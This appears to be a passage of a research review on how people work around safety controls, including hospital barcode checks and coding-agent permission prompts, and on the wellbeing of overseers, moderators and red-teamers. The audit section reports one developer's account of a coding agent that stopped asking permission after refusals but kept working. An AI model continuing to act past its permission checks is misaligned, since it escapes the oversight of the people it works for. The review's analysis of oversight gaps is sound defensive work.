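A control's log covers only the work that went through the control. If people avoid the control, the log can still look sound while the control protects less and less of the work. The right denominator is therefore all the work the control should cover, and the control's coverage is the share of that work that goes through it.

Barcode checks on hospital medicines show how much a compliance rate can depend on which cases it counts. Before giving a dose, a nurse scans the barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medicine, and the system warns the nurse if they do not match the prescription. *Barcode medication administration technology use in hospital practice* (Mulac, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2021) reports observations of 44 nurses giving 884 medicines on two Norwegian wards. Only 688 of the medicines had a barcode, and the nurses scanned 625. That is 91% of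 the medicines with a barcode, but only 71% of all the medicines. Scanning every available barcode would have raised the second figure to just 78%.

### Barcode checks in five American hospitals

The classic study of how staff avoid this check is *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* by Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008). Between 2003 and 2006 they watched nurses give medicines, interviewed nurses, pharmacists and managers, and sat in on staff meetings. They also joined one hospital's analysis of how the process could fail, and examined a month of override logs from four hospitals. The researchers used the reasons nurses entered in the logs to decide what to look for on the wards, and remarks during a medicine round pointed to causes that nobody had logged.

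Researchers identified 15 types of workaround used by hospital staff when scanning barcodes to give medicines. In seven, staff left out a step, such as scanning the wristband or having a second nurse check a high-risk medicine. In one, they did steps in the wrong order, such as recording a dose before the patient had swallowed it. The other seven involved steps that the procedure did not allow. Nurses put copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs, carts or their own belts and scanned those, muted alarms that might disturb patients, or scanned one packet several times instead of scanning each packet once.

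When staff scan a copy of a patient's wristband, the system records a complete check. It confirms that the medicine is right for the patient named on the copy, but nobody confirms that this patient is the one in the bed. Koppel and colleagues found evidence of 13 of the 15 types of workaround through direct observation, but of only three in the logs.

The study found 31 causes of workarounds, which it grouped under technology, tasks, organisation, patients and physical surroundings. Computer carts were too big for patients' rooms, batteries died, and patients chewed their wristbands. The pharmacy sent two 20 mg tablets when the scanner would accept only the barcode of a 40 mg tablet. On some medicines, a label reminding staff to scan the barcode covered the barcode. Another cause was that some nurses trusted the system so much that they stopped reading the name and dose on the medicine and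 relied on the alarm to catch mistakes. None of the workarounds was malicious, and most had several causes, so fixing one cause would rarely have ended a workaround.

Nurses overrode the check for 10.3% of the medicines they recorded and 4.2% of the patients. An override means recording a dose without a confirming scan, because the system reported a mismatch or the nurse did not or could not scan. For about 77% of the medicine overrides, the only reason nurses gave was that the barcode would not scan, so the fault could have been in the barcode, the scanner or something else. Koppel and colleagues warn that these figures do not measure how often workarounds occur. The override rate includes cases where a nurse reports a torn barcode but leaves out cases where a nurse scans a copied wristband.

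The check was still worth having. Over a later year at four of the hospitals, staff apparently responded to 23,828 mismatch warnings by changing what they were doing, for instance by fetching a different medicine.

### How often nurses avoid the check

Counting workarounds that leave no record requires direct observation. Van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues did this in four Dutch hospitals for *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (2018). Trained pharmacy students accompanied nurses on their rounds and afterwards compared what they had seen with the ward's procedures. The nurses knew they were being observed but not exactly what the students were recording. The students saw at least one workaround in 3,633 of 5,793 administrations (63%), most often a failure to scan at all. This is about six times the override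 rate in the American logs, but the hospitals, years and definitions also differed, so the gap does not show how many workarounds go unlogged.

*Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020), a later analysis of the same observations, found that workarounds were associated with workload. The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high with six or more patients per nurse as with five or fewer. At that ratio, if nurses with fewer patients used workarounds half of the time, nurses with more patients would use them about 85% of the time. The nurses' experience made no significant difference. However, average staffing differed between the four hospitals, and each used different software, so part of the apparent effect of workload could come from other differences between hospitals.

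### Permission settings for coding agents

Many users of coding agents also let them act without asking for permission. Anthropic reports, based on settings files, that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had created a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers practically as broad. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had used bypass mode, which skips permission prompts, or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode.

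Commands that a rule or the bypass mode lets through produce no prompt, so the 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that users still see.

In aggregate, the settings data are persuasive evidence of burden, because people who found the prompts useful and easy to answer would have little reason to remove them. Anthropic reports that Gusto adopted the automated check because permission fatigue was leading its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 34% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and one interviewee said there was "no way" to go through them all.

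The data are much weaker evidence of danger. The 62% includes anyone who clicked "don't ask again" once, and a minority of heavy users could account for many of the sessions in bypass mode. None of the figures measures the number of commands or the damage they could have done. Some of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed gave blanket approval but kept credentials or sensitive code off limits, and others relied on a sandbox. Anthropic published these figures, too, in support of its automated check.

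Yan's experiment suggests that protection can also fail when people approve actions themselves, not only when standing rules do it for them. In the group that wrote rules, 148 unrequested actions went through. Only 15 of these ran automatically under an "allow" rule, and participants approved the rest. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them. Participants seldom chose "allow", though, so the experiment did not test what happens when developers allow nearly everything.

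An old workaround can also weaken a new control. Users' existing rules would have carried over to Anthropic's automated check, and the broadest ones would have let commands skip it. Anthropic therefore disables those broad rules while the check is running, but they apply again if the user switches to another mode.

### When people stop using a tool

Some tools fail because people are free not to use them. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) describes an example, although the trial tested a diagnostic tool and not a safety control. The trial randomly assigned 96 British general practices to receive an AI stethoscope with training, and 109 to continue as usual. The device records heart sounds and electrical signals for 15 seconds, and its algorithms check for signs of heart failure,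 valve disease and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm.

The main analysis was by intention to treat, which compares everyone in the randomly assigned groups, whether or not they used the tool. New diagnoses of heart failure were 0.94 times as frequent in the practices given the stethoscope as in the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). Medicine Today's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* reports no significant increase in diagnoses of the other two conditions either. Providing the stethoscope brought no detectable benefit. Because this analysis counts disuse as part of the result, it is the relevant one for a health service deciding whether to introduce the device.

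Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* reports that after 12 months, 70% of the practices with the stethoscope had stopped using it or used it infrequently. Kelshiker, quoted in Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, explained that the device added extra steps and did not fit well with electronic health records.

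An average can hide this kind of decline. In the trial's protocol, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2025) planned to intervene if practices averaged fewer than five recordings a month at the six-month review. The 12,725 examinations in the trial averaged about 11 per practice per month over the year, more than twice that threshold, even though most practices had largely stopped using the device. Counting the practices that still used the device each month would have revealed the decline earlier.

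Results looked far better among patients whom doctors actually examined with the stethoscope. They were 2.33 times as likely to be newly diagnosed with heart failure as similar patients in the control group, and 3.45 times as likely to be newly diagnosed with atrial fibrillation. In StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley explains that this comparison is no longer randomised. It depends on how similar the researchers could make the two sets of patients, and they could link only about half of the examined patients to the necessary records. A commenter there, Florian Klinglmueller, adds that the examined patients were older and more often had high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease, so more of them would probably have had heart disease anyway.

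A rough calculation suggests that low use does not fully explain why the two results differ. The examinations covered at most 1.8% of the patients registered with the practices. If those patients would normally have accounted for 1.8% of heart failure diagnoses, multiplying their diagnoses by 2.33 would have raised the total by 2.4%, too little for the trial to detect. But doctors tend to examine the hearts of people who seem ill. If the examined patients' normal share of diagnoses was even 5%, the total would have risen by almost 7%, well above the 2% at the top of the confidence interval. The benefit among users was therefore probably smaller than it looked.

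The same caution applies to safeguards, because developers who keep their permission prompts may be more careful in other ways than those who bypass them.

### Four ways to measure workarounds

A coverage audit compares the control's records with a separate count of the work. For barcode checks, the count could come from the pharmacy's records of medicines supplied. For a coding agent, it could be a list of the commands that ran on the machine, which an auditor would compare with the commands that a person or automated check examined.

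To meet the standard in Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), an American hospital must have the barcode system in every unit of the listed types, and staff in those units must scan both patient and medicine in 95% of bedside administrations. This prevents a hospital from qualifying by reporting only its best ward. Because scans of copied wristbands would still count, Leapfrog also requires hospitals to adopt at least six of eight practices for preventing workarounds. TechTarget reports that the share of hospitals meeting the standard rose from 47% in 2018 to 93% in 2025. Even so, the review *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* still lists unusable barcodes, inflexible systems and distractions among the obstacles, much as Koppel and colleagues did.

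The audit should count actions as well as requests for permission, because an agent may also find a way around a refusal. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, the agent stopped asking but kept working. The developer could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative. A list of the commands that ran would have helped the developer find out.

Direct observation can reveal workarounds that leave no trace, such as a nurse scanning a barcode on her belt. It is expensive and probably underestimates how often workarounds happen, since people are likely to follow the rules more closely when watched. Researchers could similarly observe developers who use coding agents, by sitting with them or recording their screens with permission.

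Configuration surveys are cheap and can cover thousands of users or projects, but they record what people have set up, not what happens when the agent runs. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined coding-agent files in 3,171 public code repositories. It found at least one of six kinds of exposure or departure from specifications in 15.4% of the 2,660 complete setups, but did not measure the consequences. The study's scanner and the automated audit of its results also made the same error about a documented exception to a permission rule. Two programs can therefore agree about a setting and both be wrong, so surveyors need to check what the setting means in each version of the software.

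Interviews can explain why people avoid a control. In an amnesty interview, the employer promises not to punish anyone for what they admit, because people may otherwise be afraid to describe a workaround. Several nurses told Mulac and colleagues that they did not use the scanner every day, and they tended to abandon it when the ward was busy because they felt it slowed them down. Settings files and scan counts do not record that reason. But a few interviews cannot establish how common a workaround is, so they are most useful for deciding what an audit or an observer should count.

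### Bad rules and dangerous workarounds

The reason people avoid a control does not determine how much protection is lost when they do. A badly designed rule can lead to a harmless workaround or a deadly one. Koppel and colleagues say that workarounds "may be beneficial, neutral, or dangerous".

The reason can even determine whether something is a workaround. The review *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings* counted skipping the check of a patient's identity band as a workaround when nurses skipped it because of the time it took. A nurse who forgets the check has made an error, and changing the rule may not help her.

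A workaround that nearly everyone uses probably has a shared cause. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration* compared 2,008 infusions at 16 English hospital trusts with each trust's own policy. Staff departed from policy in 48% of infusions overall, with rates at individual trusts ranging from 9.9% to 100%. Differences in how careful staff were are unlikely to explain so wide a range. When every infusion at a trust departs from its policy, the policy itself is the obvious thing to examine.

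An investigator can judge how dangerous a workaround is by listing what must happen for the control to work and checking which of those steps the workaround removes. Lichtner and Dowding, in *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration*, note that the barcode check can prevent an error only if the nurse completes it before giving the medicine, and for one patient at a time. A nurse who cannot scan a torn barcode but carefully compares the label with the prescription keeps much of the protection. One who scans a copied wristband at the nursing station loses the check on the patient's identity, even if she has a good reason. Similarly, bypassing prompts is far more dangerous on a machine that controls a live system than in a sandbox.

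In the Dutch hospitals, the odds of a medication error were about three times as high when a nurse used a workaround, but the workarounds may not have caused all the extra errors. Missed doses made up 78% of the errors, and scanning the medicine in the nurse's hand would not obviously prevent them. A hectic round could also cause both the workaround and the missed dose. The Norwegian study gives more direct evidence of the errors that skipping the scan could let through. For 11 of the 213 patients, scanning stopped a nurse from giving a medicine that someone had wrongly put in the patient's drawer.

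A hospital or software company can test its explanation by removing the suspected obstacle and measuring coverage again. If nurses start scanning once every medicine has a readable barcode, missing barcodes were the problem, but if they still scan copied wristbands, the hospital has to look for another cause. Koppel and colleagues recommend making a policy easier to follow than to work around, and coaching staff instead of punishing them where that is impossible. Because repairs take time, a dangerous workaround needs an immediate substitute. For example, nurses who don't want to wake a sleeping patient need another reliable way to confirm the patient's identity.

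## Surveys and interviews on workload, exhaustion and moral injury

Settings files and ward observations can show that people avoid a control, but they reveal little about how the work affects those who do it faithfully, so researchers have to ask them. Questionnaires produce scores that researchers can compare between groups and over time, while interviews bring up burdens that the questionnaires' designers didn't anticipate. The answers are fairly direct evidence of harm to people, but few researchers have tested whether they also predict missed errors.

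### Scales for workload and burnout

| Questionnaire | What people rate | Items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | Demands of a task they have just done | 6 | Average of the ratings, often from 0 to 100 |
| Maslach Burnout Inventory | Exhaustion, detachment and accomplishment at work | 22 in the version for human services | Three separate scores |
| PCL-5 | Symptoms of post-traumatic stress in the past month | 20 | 0 to 80 |
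| Moral Injury Events Scale | Moral violations and betrayals, and distress about them | 9 | Agreement on a six-point scale |
| Moral Injury Outcome Scale | Shame and loss of trust after a moral violation | 14 | 0 to 56 |

Hart and Staveland developed NASA-TLX, the Task Load Index, at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. Someone who has just finished a task rates its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, then how well they did, how hard they worked and how frustrated they felt. In the original version, they also go through all 15 pairs of these dimensions and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The more often they choose a dimension, the more its rating counts, up to a third of the total weight. Many researchers now skip the comparisons and average the six ratings, a version known as Raw TLX. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), nearly 10%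 of the papers at the 2024 CHI conference, the leading meeting on human-computer interaction, used the questionnaire.

Scores from different studies are often not comparable. *Prompt-with-Me* (2025), which tested a prompt management tool, used ratings from 0 to 100 and found an average of 21. *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026) used a seven-point scale, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* used a five-point scale and reworded the performance item to cover feedback on the AI's plan. The performance item needs particular care because a high number on the original scale means poor performance. *Supporting Researcher Control* describes reversing the performance ratings before analysis, but then treats a high average of 5.78 as a sign that participants were confident. If the ratings had already been reversed,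 5.78 would mean that participants thought they had done badly.

The average can also hide the burden of reviewing, which is almost entirely mental. A reviewer who rates mental demand at 90, effort at 80, frustration at 70 and time pressure at 60 has an overall score of only 50 if she rates physical demand at zero and her own performance as perfect. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it could truthfully report a very low workload, so a lower score after a redesign is an improvement only if reviewers' catch rate has not fallen.

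Burnout builds up over months, unlike workload, which concerns a single task. The standard measure of burnout is the Maslach Burnout Inventory. In the version for human services, people rate how often they have each of 22 feelings, from never to every day. The three scores cover emotional exhaustion, detachment from the people they serve, and a sense of accomplishment, which is low in burnout. A labeller who never meets anybody may not know who "the people they serve" are. A general version for other occupations avoids this problem.

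### Scales for trauma and moral injury

The PCL-5 is a common checklist for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). People rate from 0 to 4 how much each of 20 symptoms, such as unwanted memories or trouble sleeping, has bothered them in the past month. A total at or above a cutoff of about 31 to 33 suggests probable PTSD, but a clinician has to make the diagnosis. The American diagnostic criteria exclude events seen only on a screen unless watching them was part of the person's job, so a content moderator can qualify.

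Moral injury overlaps with moral distress, trauma and burnout, and a person could have all four at once. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of moral injury by Litz and colleagues, in which the moral violation leads to guilt and shame about oneself. For example, a moderator might have to leave a video online because the policy permits it, although she is sure it will hurt someone. She then feels moral distress, a term from nursing ethics for knowing the right thing to do and being unable to do it. If she is still ashamed months later and no longer trusts her employer, she may have a moral injury. Intrusive images from the video are a symptom of trauma, while exhaustion from the length of the queue is closer to burnout.

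The Moral Injury Events Scale and the Moral Injury Outcome Scale both come from research on military personnel. The Events Scale includes statements about seeing morally wrong things, acting against one's own values and feeling betrayed by leaders. Some items record that an event happened and others that it was distressing. A moderator sees morally wrong things every day, so she would score high on several items even if she were coping well. The Outcome Scale avoids this by measuring only the consequences, with seven statements about shame and seven about lost trust. But people answer it with a particular event in mind, which may not suit a labeller whose distress comes from thousands of small decisions.

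There is little evidence that any of these scales works for reviewers or labellers. Two studies of content moderators checked whether the items on their questionnaires rise and fall together, using Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reports an alpha of 0.81 for CORE-10, a ten-item measure of general distress over the past week, and 0.88 for a scale of secondary trauma, meaning trauma from other people's suffering. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) used ProQOL, a 30-item scale, and reports alphas of 0.74 to 0.81 for burnout and 0.87 to 0.89 for secondary trauma. These values are acceptable, but items can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. Neither study compared the scores with clinical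 diagnoses or with the quality of the moderators' decisions, and neither used a moral injury scale.

The scales also do not clearly distinguish the conditions they are named after. General distress and secondary trauma correlated at 0.77 in Spence and DeMarco's data, and burnout and secondary trauma correlated at 0.71 at the first survey in Savio and colleagues' data. Moderators may often suffer from both conditions, or people who feel bad may agree with most negative statements. Either way, a high burnout score alone is a poor reason to prescribe rest instead of treatment for trauma.

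### Low fatigue without protection

One of the junior doctors Newton and colleagues interviewed said that the hospital's alerts were not effective, "so we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". This doctor would score well on a fatigue questionnaire, but the low burden is a sign that the control has failed, because an alert doesn't protect anyone once the doctor has given up on it.

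Others felt little fatigue for better reasons, so low fatigue can accompany attention as well as indifference. Some saw alerts as part of the job, or as a chance to make sure they had the whole picture. Doctors valued alerts about discharge medicines because a mistake could be disastrous and they would be legally responsible. More senior participants said alerts took them less effort than when they were new.

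Fatigue may even fall as a control gets worse. Some doctors at first read alerts carefully and found it tiring, then gradually began to dismiss them to save effort. Newton and colleagues suggest that fast overrides may protect doctors from overload and burnout. If so, a hospital that surveyed its staff every year could see fatigue rise at first, then fall because doctors had stopped reading the alerts.

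The interviews also identified causes that override logs don't record. New doctors watched colleagues click alerts away with a complaint and learned to do the same. Alerts that went to a whole team got less attention because, as one doctor put it, "it's everyone's job". Pagers, phone calls and messages competed with the alerts for attention, and fatigue came in waves on busy days. The 20 doctors were volunteers from urban hospitals. Newton and colleagues had no records of how these doctors responded to alerts, so they could not check whether those who claimed to recognise an alert at a glance were usually right. They recommend using self-reports alongside system records, which would help with this check.

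### Work design for overseers

Work design is the study of how the content and organisation of a job affect the person who does it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) applied it to AI oversight in four workshops with 12 people who had marked student work in computer science or psychology. Each participant had 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had marked 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed the experience and designed a better interface on paper.

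Most participants began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and soon realised they could not finish. One participant knew the task was oversight but fell back on old habits because the layout looked like an ordinary exam. Participants reported feeling unsupported, bored, tired or useless. They were happier when they chose a narrower goal, such as making sure no student failed because of the AI's mistake.

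Faas and colleagues interpret these reactions using the SMART model, which describes good work as stimulating, offering mastery and autonomy, connecting people with others, and making tolerable demands. From the model and the workshops, they derived 12 design considerations. For example, an interface could have a button for changing a mark but none for accepting one, so that overseers do not feel obliged to rule on every answer. It could also collect borderline cases in one place or let overseers share odd answers.

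Some of these ideas could make the work more pleasant but the oversight worse. Several participants wanted a humanlike AI to talk to, and Faas and colleagues warn that this may increase bias. Removing the accept button makes it easier to skip answers, which is sensible only if the overseer can tell which ones need checking. The workshops did not measure how many marking errors participants caught with either the original materials or the new designs. No participant oversaw the AI for longer than 20 minutes, so their boredom is weak evidence of how people would feel after a year in such a job. The study is better evidence of how quickly an unclear role causes frustration than of how to prevent it.

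### Mental fatigue among people who supervise AI

In March 2026, researchers from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside, published a survey of 1,488 full-time workers in the United States. It asked whether they had ever had mental fatigue beyond what their minds could handle from "excessive use of, interaction with, and/or oversight of AI tools". The researchers call this fatigue "AI brain fry". According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced it.

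The wording makes the 14% hard to interpret. Anyone who had felt this way once would truthfully answer yes, so the figure is not the share of workers who are currently fatigued. The question also combines using AI with overseeing it, and tired workers had to decide whether AI was to blame before answering.

The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* reports that workers whose AI use demanded a lot of oversight put in 14% more mental effort and had 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, gives reading and interpreting a model's text as an example of high oversight, in contrast to leaving an agent to do administrative tasks. The workers who did more oversight may also have had harder jobs. The share reporting brain fry was 26% in marketing and 6% in legal departments, so the type of work, or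 at least the way people use AI in it, seems to matter a great deal.

Julie Bedard, who co-wrote the BCG study, told Rogelberg that companies should redesign roles and train staff, not give up AI. That may be good advice, but BCG sells advice on introducing AI, so it has a commercial interest in finding problems that better management can solve.

SolarWinds, which sells IT management software, commissioned a survey of more than a thousand IT professionals in Britain, the United States and India. Computer Weekly's *IT workers say AI is making their jobs more demanding* reports that 71% considered their jobs more demanding because of AI. Two-thirds said that AI had reduced manual work, but only 19% said that it had reduced their cognitive load. Some of the others will have noticed no change in cognitive load, while about two-fifths of British respondents reported an increase.

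The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues were more positive, with 72% agreeing that agents reduced the mental effort their tasks required, even though most found much of the supervision very demanding. Wu and colleagues wrote their own questions and do not present them as validated scales. The contrast suggests that a sponsor could get a favorable or unfavorable result by choosing whether to ask about the task, where AI helps, or about supervising the AI. It would be more useful to record how long people spend on supervision and what it replaces.

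### Symptoms among content moderators

Spence and DeMarco surveyed moderators at an international entertainment company, and 160 of about 200 responded. On CORE-10, a distress questionnaire scored from 0 to 40, 24% had moderate to severe distress. About a third scored 13 or more, a level associated with clinical depression. The average score was 10.7, compared with 4.7 in a study of the general population.

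For another comparison, Spence and DeMarco cite a study of students in which 17% had moderate to severe distress. The seven-point gap is barely larger than the margin of error for 160 moderators. The moderators were also mostly men in Asia with an average age of 30, so neither students nor the general population is a close match. Customer support staff at the same company would have been a better comparison group. Of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support jobs there, half said their wellbeing had improved. They may have preferred the work, or the company's support service for moderators may have been better.

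Distress was more closely related to how often moderators saw distressing content than to whether they had the job title. The 29% who saw it daily scored about 4.5 points higher for distress than those who saw it weekly or monthly. There was no similar difference between the weekly or monthly group and those who saw it less often. The result is consistent with daily exposure being harmful, but moderators were reporting how often they saw content that they themselves found distressing. Someone who is already depressed may find more of the same queue distressing, which would produce part of the pattern.

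Savio and colleagues, who all worked for the outsourcing company TaskUs, followed 311 of its moderators while they took part in its resilience programme. The average secondary trauma score stayed close to 21 on a scale from 10 to 50, where 22 or less counts as low. Among the 131 moderators who completed all three surveys, average burnout rose from 16.9 to 18.0, which is also low. The researchers describe an 18-month study, but at the last survey the average moderator had been in the job for less than 14 months.

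Savio and colleagues interpret the stable scores as consistent with a benefit from the programme. Without a comparison group, the scores are equally consistent with the programme having no effect on people who were already coping. TaskUs screens applicants for psychological resilience, and it gave these moderators paid time for the sessions. Savio and colleagues argue that withholding support from a control group would have been unethical. They suggest that future research compare two programmes, which would not require withholding support.

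Neither study covered people who label data to train AI. These workers may see material similar to what moderators see, but their pay, contracts and access to counselling can be very different. The outsourcing company Sama stopped moderating content for Meta but continued other work, including AI data labelling. According to AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026), it gave notice to 1,108 staff after Meta ended a major contract. Results from moderators with secure jobs and paid wellness sessions may therefore understate distress among labellers.

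### The medical reports in the Kenyan case

Former Facebook moderators in Nairobi are suing Meta, Sama and others. *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) reports that the psychiatrist Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, diagnosed more than 140 of them with PTSD and other conditions. Their lawyers filed his reports in court on 4 December 2024. In an affidavit quoted on the website of BHRRC, a business and human rights organisation, Kanyanya said that many were still in a "precarious emotional state" about a year after they stopped moderating.

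These diagnoses are stronger evidence about each person than questionnaire scores, because a psychiatrist can ask about other causes and judge how much the symptoms disrupt the person's life. They also cover people a workplace survey would have missed, because they had all left the job.

But the claimants are not a random sample of moderators, because those who felt well had much less reason to join a claim for psychological harm. Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* quotes a case title that lists 185 petitioners, so roughly three-quarters of them have a diagnosis. If the 185 came from a workforce of 1,000 and 20% of the others were ill, the rate for the whole workforce would be about 30%, less than half the rate among the claimants. The true difference is unknown because nobody examined a random sample of the moderators who did not sue.

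The cause is also in dispute. The claimants describe watching videos of murder and child abuse for hours, with low pay and too little counselling. Sama has said it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support, and Meta says it requires its contractors to provide support on site. By the time of the examinations, the claimants had also lost their jobs and were in a long legal fight, either of which could worsen anyone's mental health. They are seeking $1.6 billion, and Kanyanya's reports are part of their evidence. None of this shows the diagnoses are wrong. The case was before the court again on 19 October 2026. Even if a judgment settles who is liable, it might not show how common such illness is among moderators.

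### Red-teamers

Red-teamers test AI models by trying to make them produce harmful output. Unlike moderators, they help create the harmful material. A red-teamer may have to write as a white supremacist to see whether the model will join in, then record the result and start again. Pendse and colleagues call this interactional labour and argue that it carries its own psychological risks, including moral injury.

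Their case rests mostly on comparisons with other settings. American veterans who had killed someone in war had more symptoms of PTSD than other veterans, even after researchers controlled for how much violence the veterans had seen. In a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, people showed signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a character they knew was not real. More direct evidence comes from interviews they cite, in which red-teamers described guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts.

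The interviews show that some red-teamers suffer, but not how many. Red-teaming is only remotely comparable to killing in war, and stress during an experiment is different from a lasting injury. Red-teamers know that their work is meant to prevent harm, which may ease their guilt, although confidentiality rules can keep them from seeing whether it did prevent any. Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that red-teamers in a study by Anthropic felt positive about their tasks. They propose adapting protective practices from actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators, but have not tested whether these work for red-teamers.

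They cite a survey by Spence and others for the claim that 93.1% of moderators had moderate to severe distress, but Spence and DeMarco put the share in their own earlier research at 34.6%. The two figures may come from different surveys or cut-offs. The lower one is safer to use because it comes from researchers describing their own results.

### Distress and the quality of decisions

Many writers on AI oversight assume that exhausted or distressed people make worse decisions. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) connects the strain of checking AI-written code with weaker decisions, but relies partly on commentary from websites and the business press. It describes a plausible mechanism, in which engineers make more small decisions, switch often between prompting and reviewing, and compare options that all look correct. To show that this leads to bad decisions, researchers would have to measure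 the strain and the quality of the decisions separately.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Developers tended to agree more strongly if they found it more demanding to monitor agents during other tasks (correlation 0.24) or to handle approval requests and interruptions (0.22). Each demand accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. The survey found no reliable link with the other eight supervision activities. Developers who felt pressure to keep up with others were also more likely to approve such code, which suggests that haste may explain part of the result.

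In the BCG survey, people with brain fry reported 39% more major errors and 33% more decision fatigue. Respondents reported both their own symptoms and their own errors. Someone who feels overwhelmed may remember more of her mistakes or judge them more harshly, and a worker who never notices her errors will report none. Self-reports are a poor substitute for checking performance directly, as earlier experiments found for confidence.

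For content moderation, the link between distress and label quality is largely an assumption. Neither Spence and DeMarco nor Savio and colleagues recorded how accurate the moderators' decisions were. It is also unclear how distress would affect those decisions. A moderator who cannot bear to look closely may wrongly remove more acceptable posts and miss more harmful ones, which would lower her discrimination (d′). Another may remove anything upsetting to be rid of it, which would shift her criterion. Overall accuracy might not reveal this shift if the additional harmful posts she caught offset her additional wrongful removals.

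Guilt can make reviewers lenient. In workshops by Faas and colleagues, one participant checked answers to which the AI had given full marks and felt bad about taking points away from students. Another preferred to look for marks that were too low, reasoning that extra points would not hurt anybody. These are only two remarks, and no real marks were at stake. Still, they suggest that moral discomfort can lead reviewers to miss errors even when they are not exhausted. A reviewer who has to suspend someone's account might well feel the same discomfort.

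Evidence on absence and turnover is also indirect. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, 9% said the company's wellbeing service had led them to take fewer sick days, but the researchers had no attendance records. In the BCG survey, 34% of workers with brain fry intended to quit, compared with 25% of the others. This is a difference between two groups at one time, though some press reports treat it as a rise. Many people who intend to quit never do, and departures would harm a control only if the replacements were worse at the job or arrived too late.

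A company could test the link between distress and accuracy by mixing planted items into moderators' queues and asking each moderator a few questions about distress every week. Comparing each moderator's bad weeks with her better ones would control for lasting differences between people. To learn about causes, the company could randomly assign extra breaks or a change of content and measure both distress and accuracy afterwards. Blurring images would be less suitable because it hides details, which could change accuracy for reasons unrelated to distress. Savio and colleagues do cite studies in which blurring reduced negative feelings without making moderators less efficient.

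### Who answers and who is missing

Surveys of current staff miss people who left because the job harmed them. All 311 moderators in the TaskUs study had answered a second survey after at least five months in the job, so the sample excluded anyone who left before then.

The averages that Savio and colleagues published imply that the 180 people missing from the third survey had an average burnout score of about 19.4 at the second survey, compared with 17.7 for the 131 who stayed in the study. The gap is larger than the whole rise in burnout over the study among those who stayed. Some of the 180 had started too late to reach a third survey, and Savio and colleagues do not know how many had quit. But the gap is what one would expect if struggling moderators were more likely to drop out of the study.

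A high response rate limits this problem only for current staff. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, 39 of the 160 moderators who answered had moderate to severe distress. The rate among all the company's moderators could be anywhere from about 20%, if none of the roughly 40 who did not answer had that level of distress, to about 40%, if all of them did. The rate among former moderators could fall outside this range.

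Bias can also exaggerate distress. Spence and DeMarco suspect that traumatised moderators were more motivated to answer their earlier surveys, which were open to anyone online. Payment attracts invalid responses. Wu and colleagues, who offered $6, kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates and those that failed attention checks or were completed too quickly.

Employees may also hide symptoms if they think a manager could identify them. About 31% of the moderators Spence and DeMarco surveyed were at least somewhat concerned about the confidentiality of the company's wellbeing service, and these moderators were more distressed. The survey itself was anonymous, but it recorded sex, age, location and time in the job. Only two respondents were in Europe and one was in South America, so location alone could have identified them to someone who knew the team. TaskUs moderators had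 to trust their employer's own researchers, who promised that answers would not affect their jobs.

When responses are anonymous, researchers cannot link a person's distress to their later errors, absences or resignation. An outside institution could hold the key that links responses to these records, contact people after they leave, and give the employer results only for groups large enough that individuals cannot be identified. Workers would still have to believe that the employer could not obtain the key.

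## Fear of retaliation and missing reports

Workers who worry that their employer could trace their survey answers have the same reason not to report faults in the system they oversee. If a moderation team files two reports in a year, there may have been few faults, or its members may have kept quiet because the last person to complain lost her shifts. To find out which explanation is right, someone has to check for faults without relying on staff reports.

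### Reports compared with an independent search

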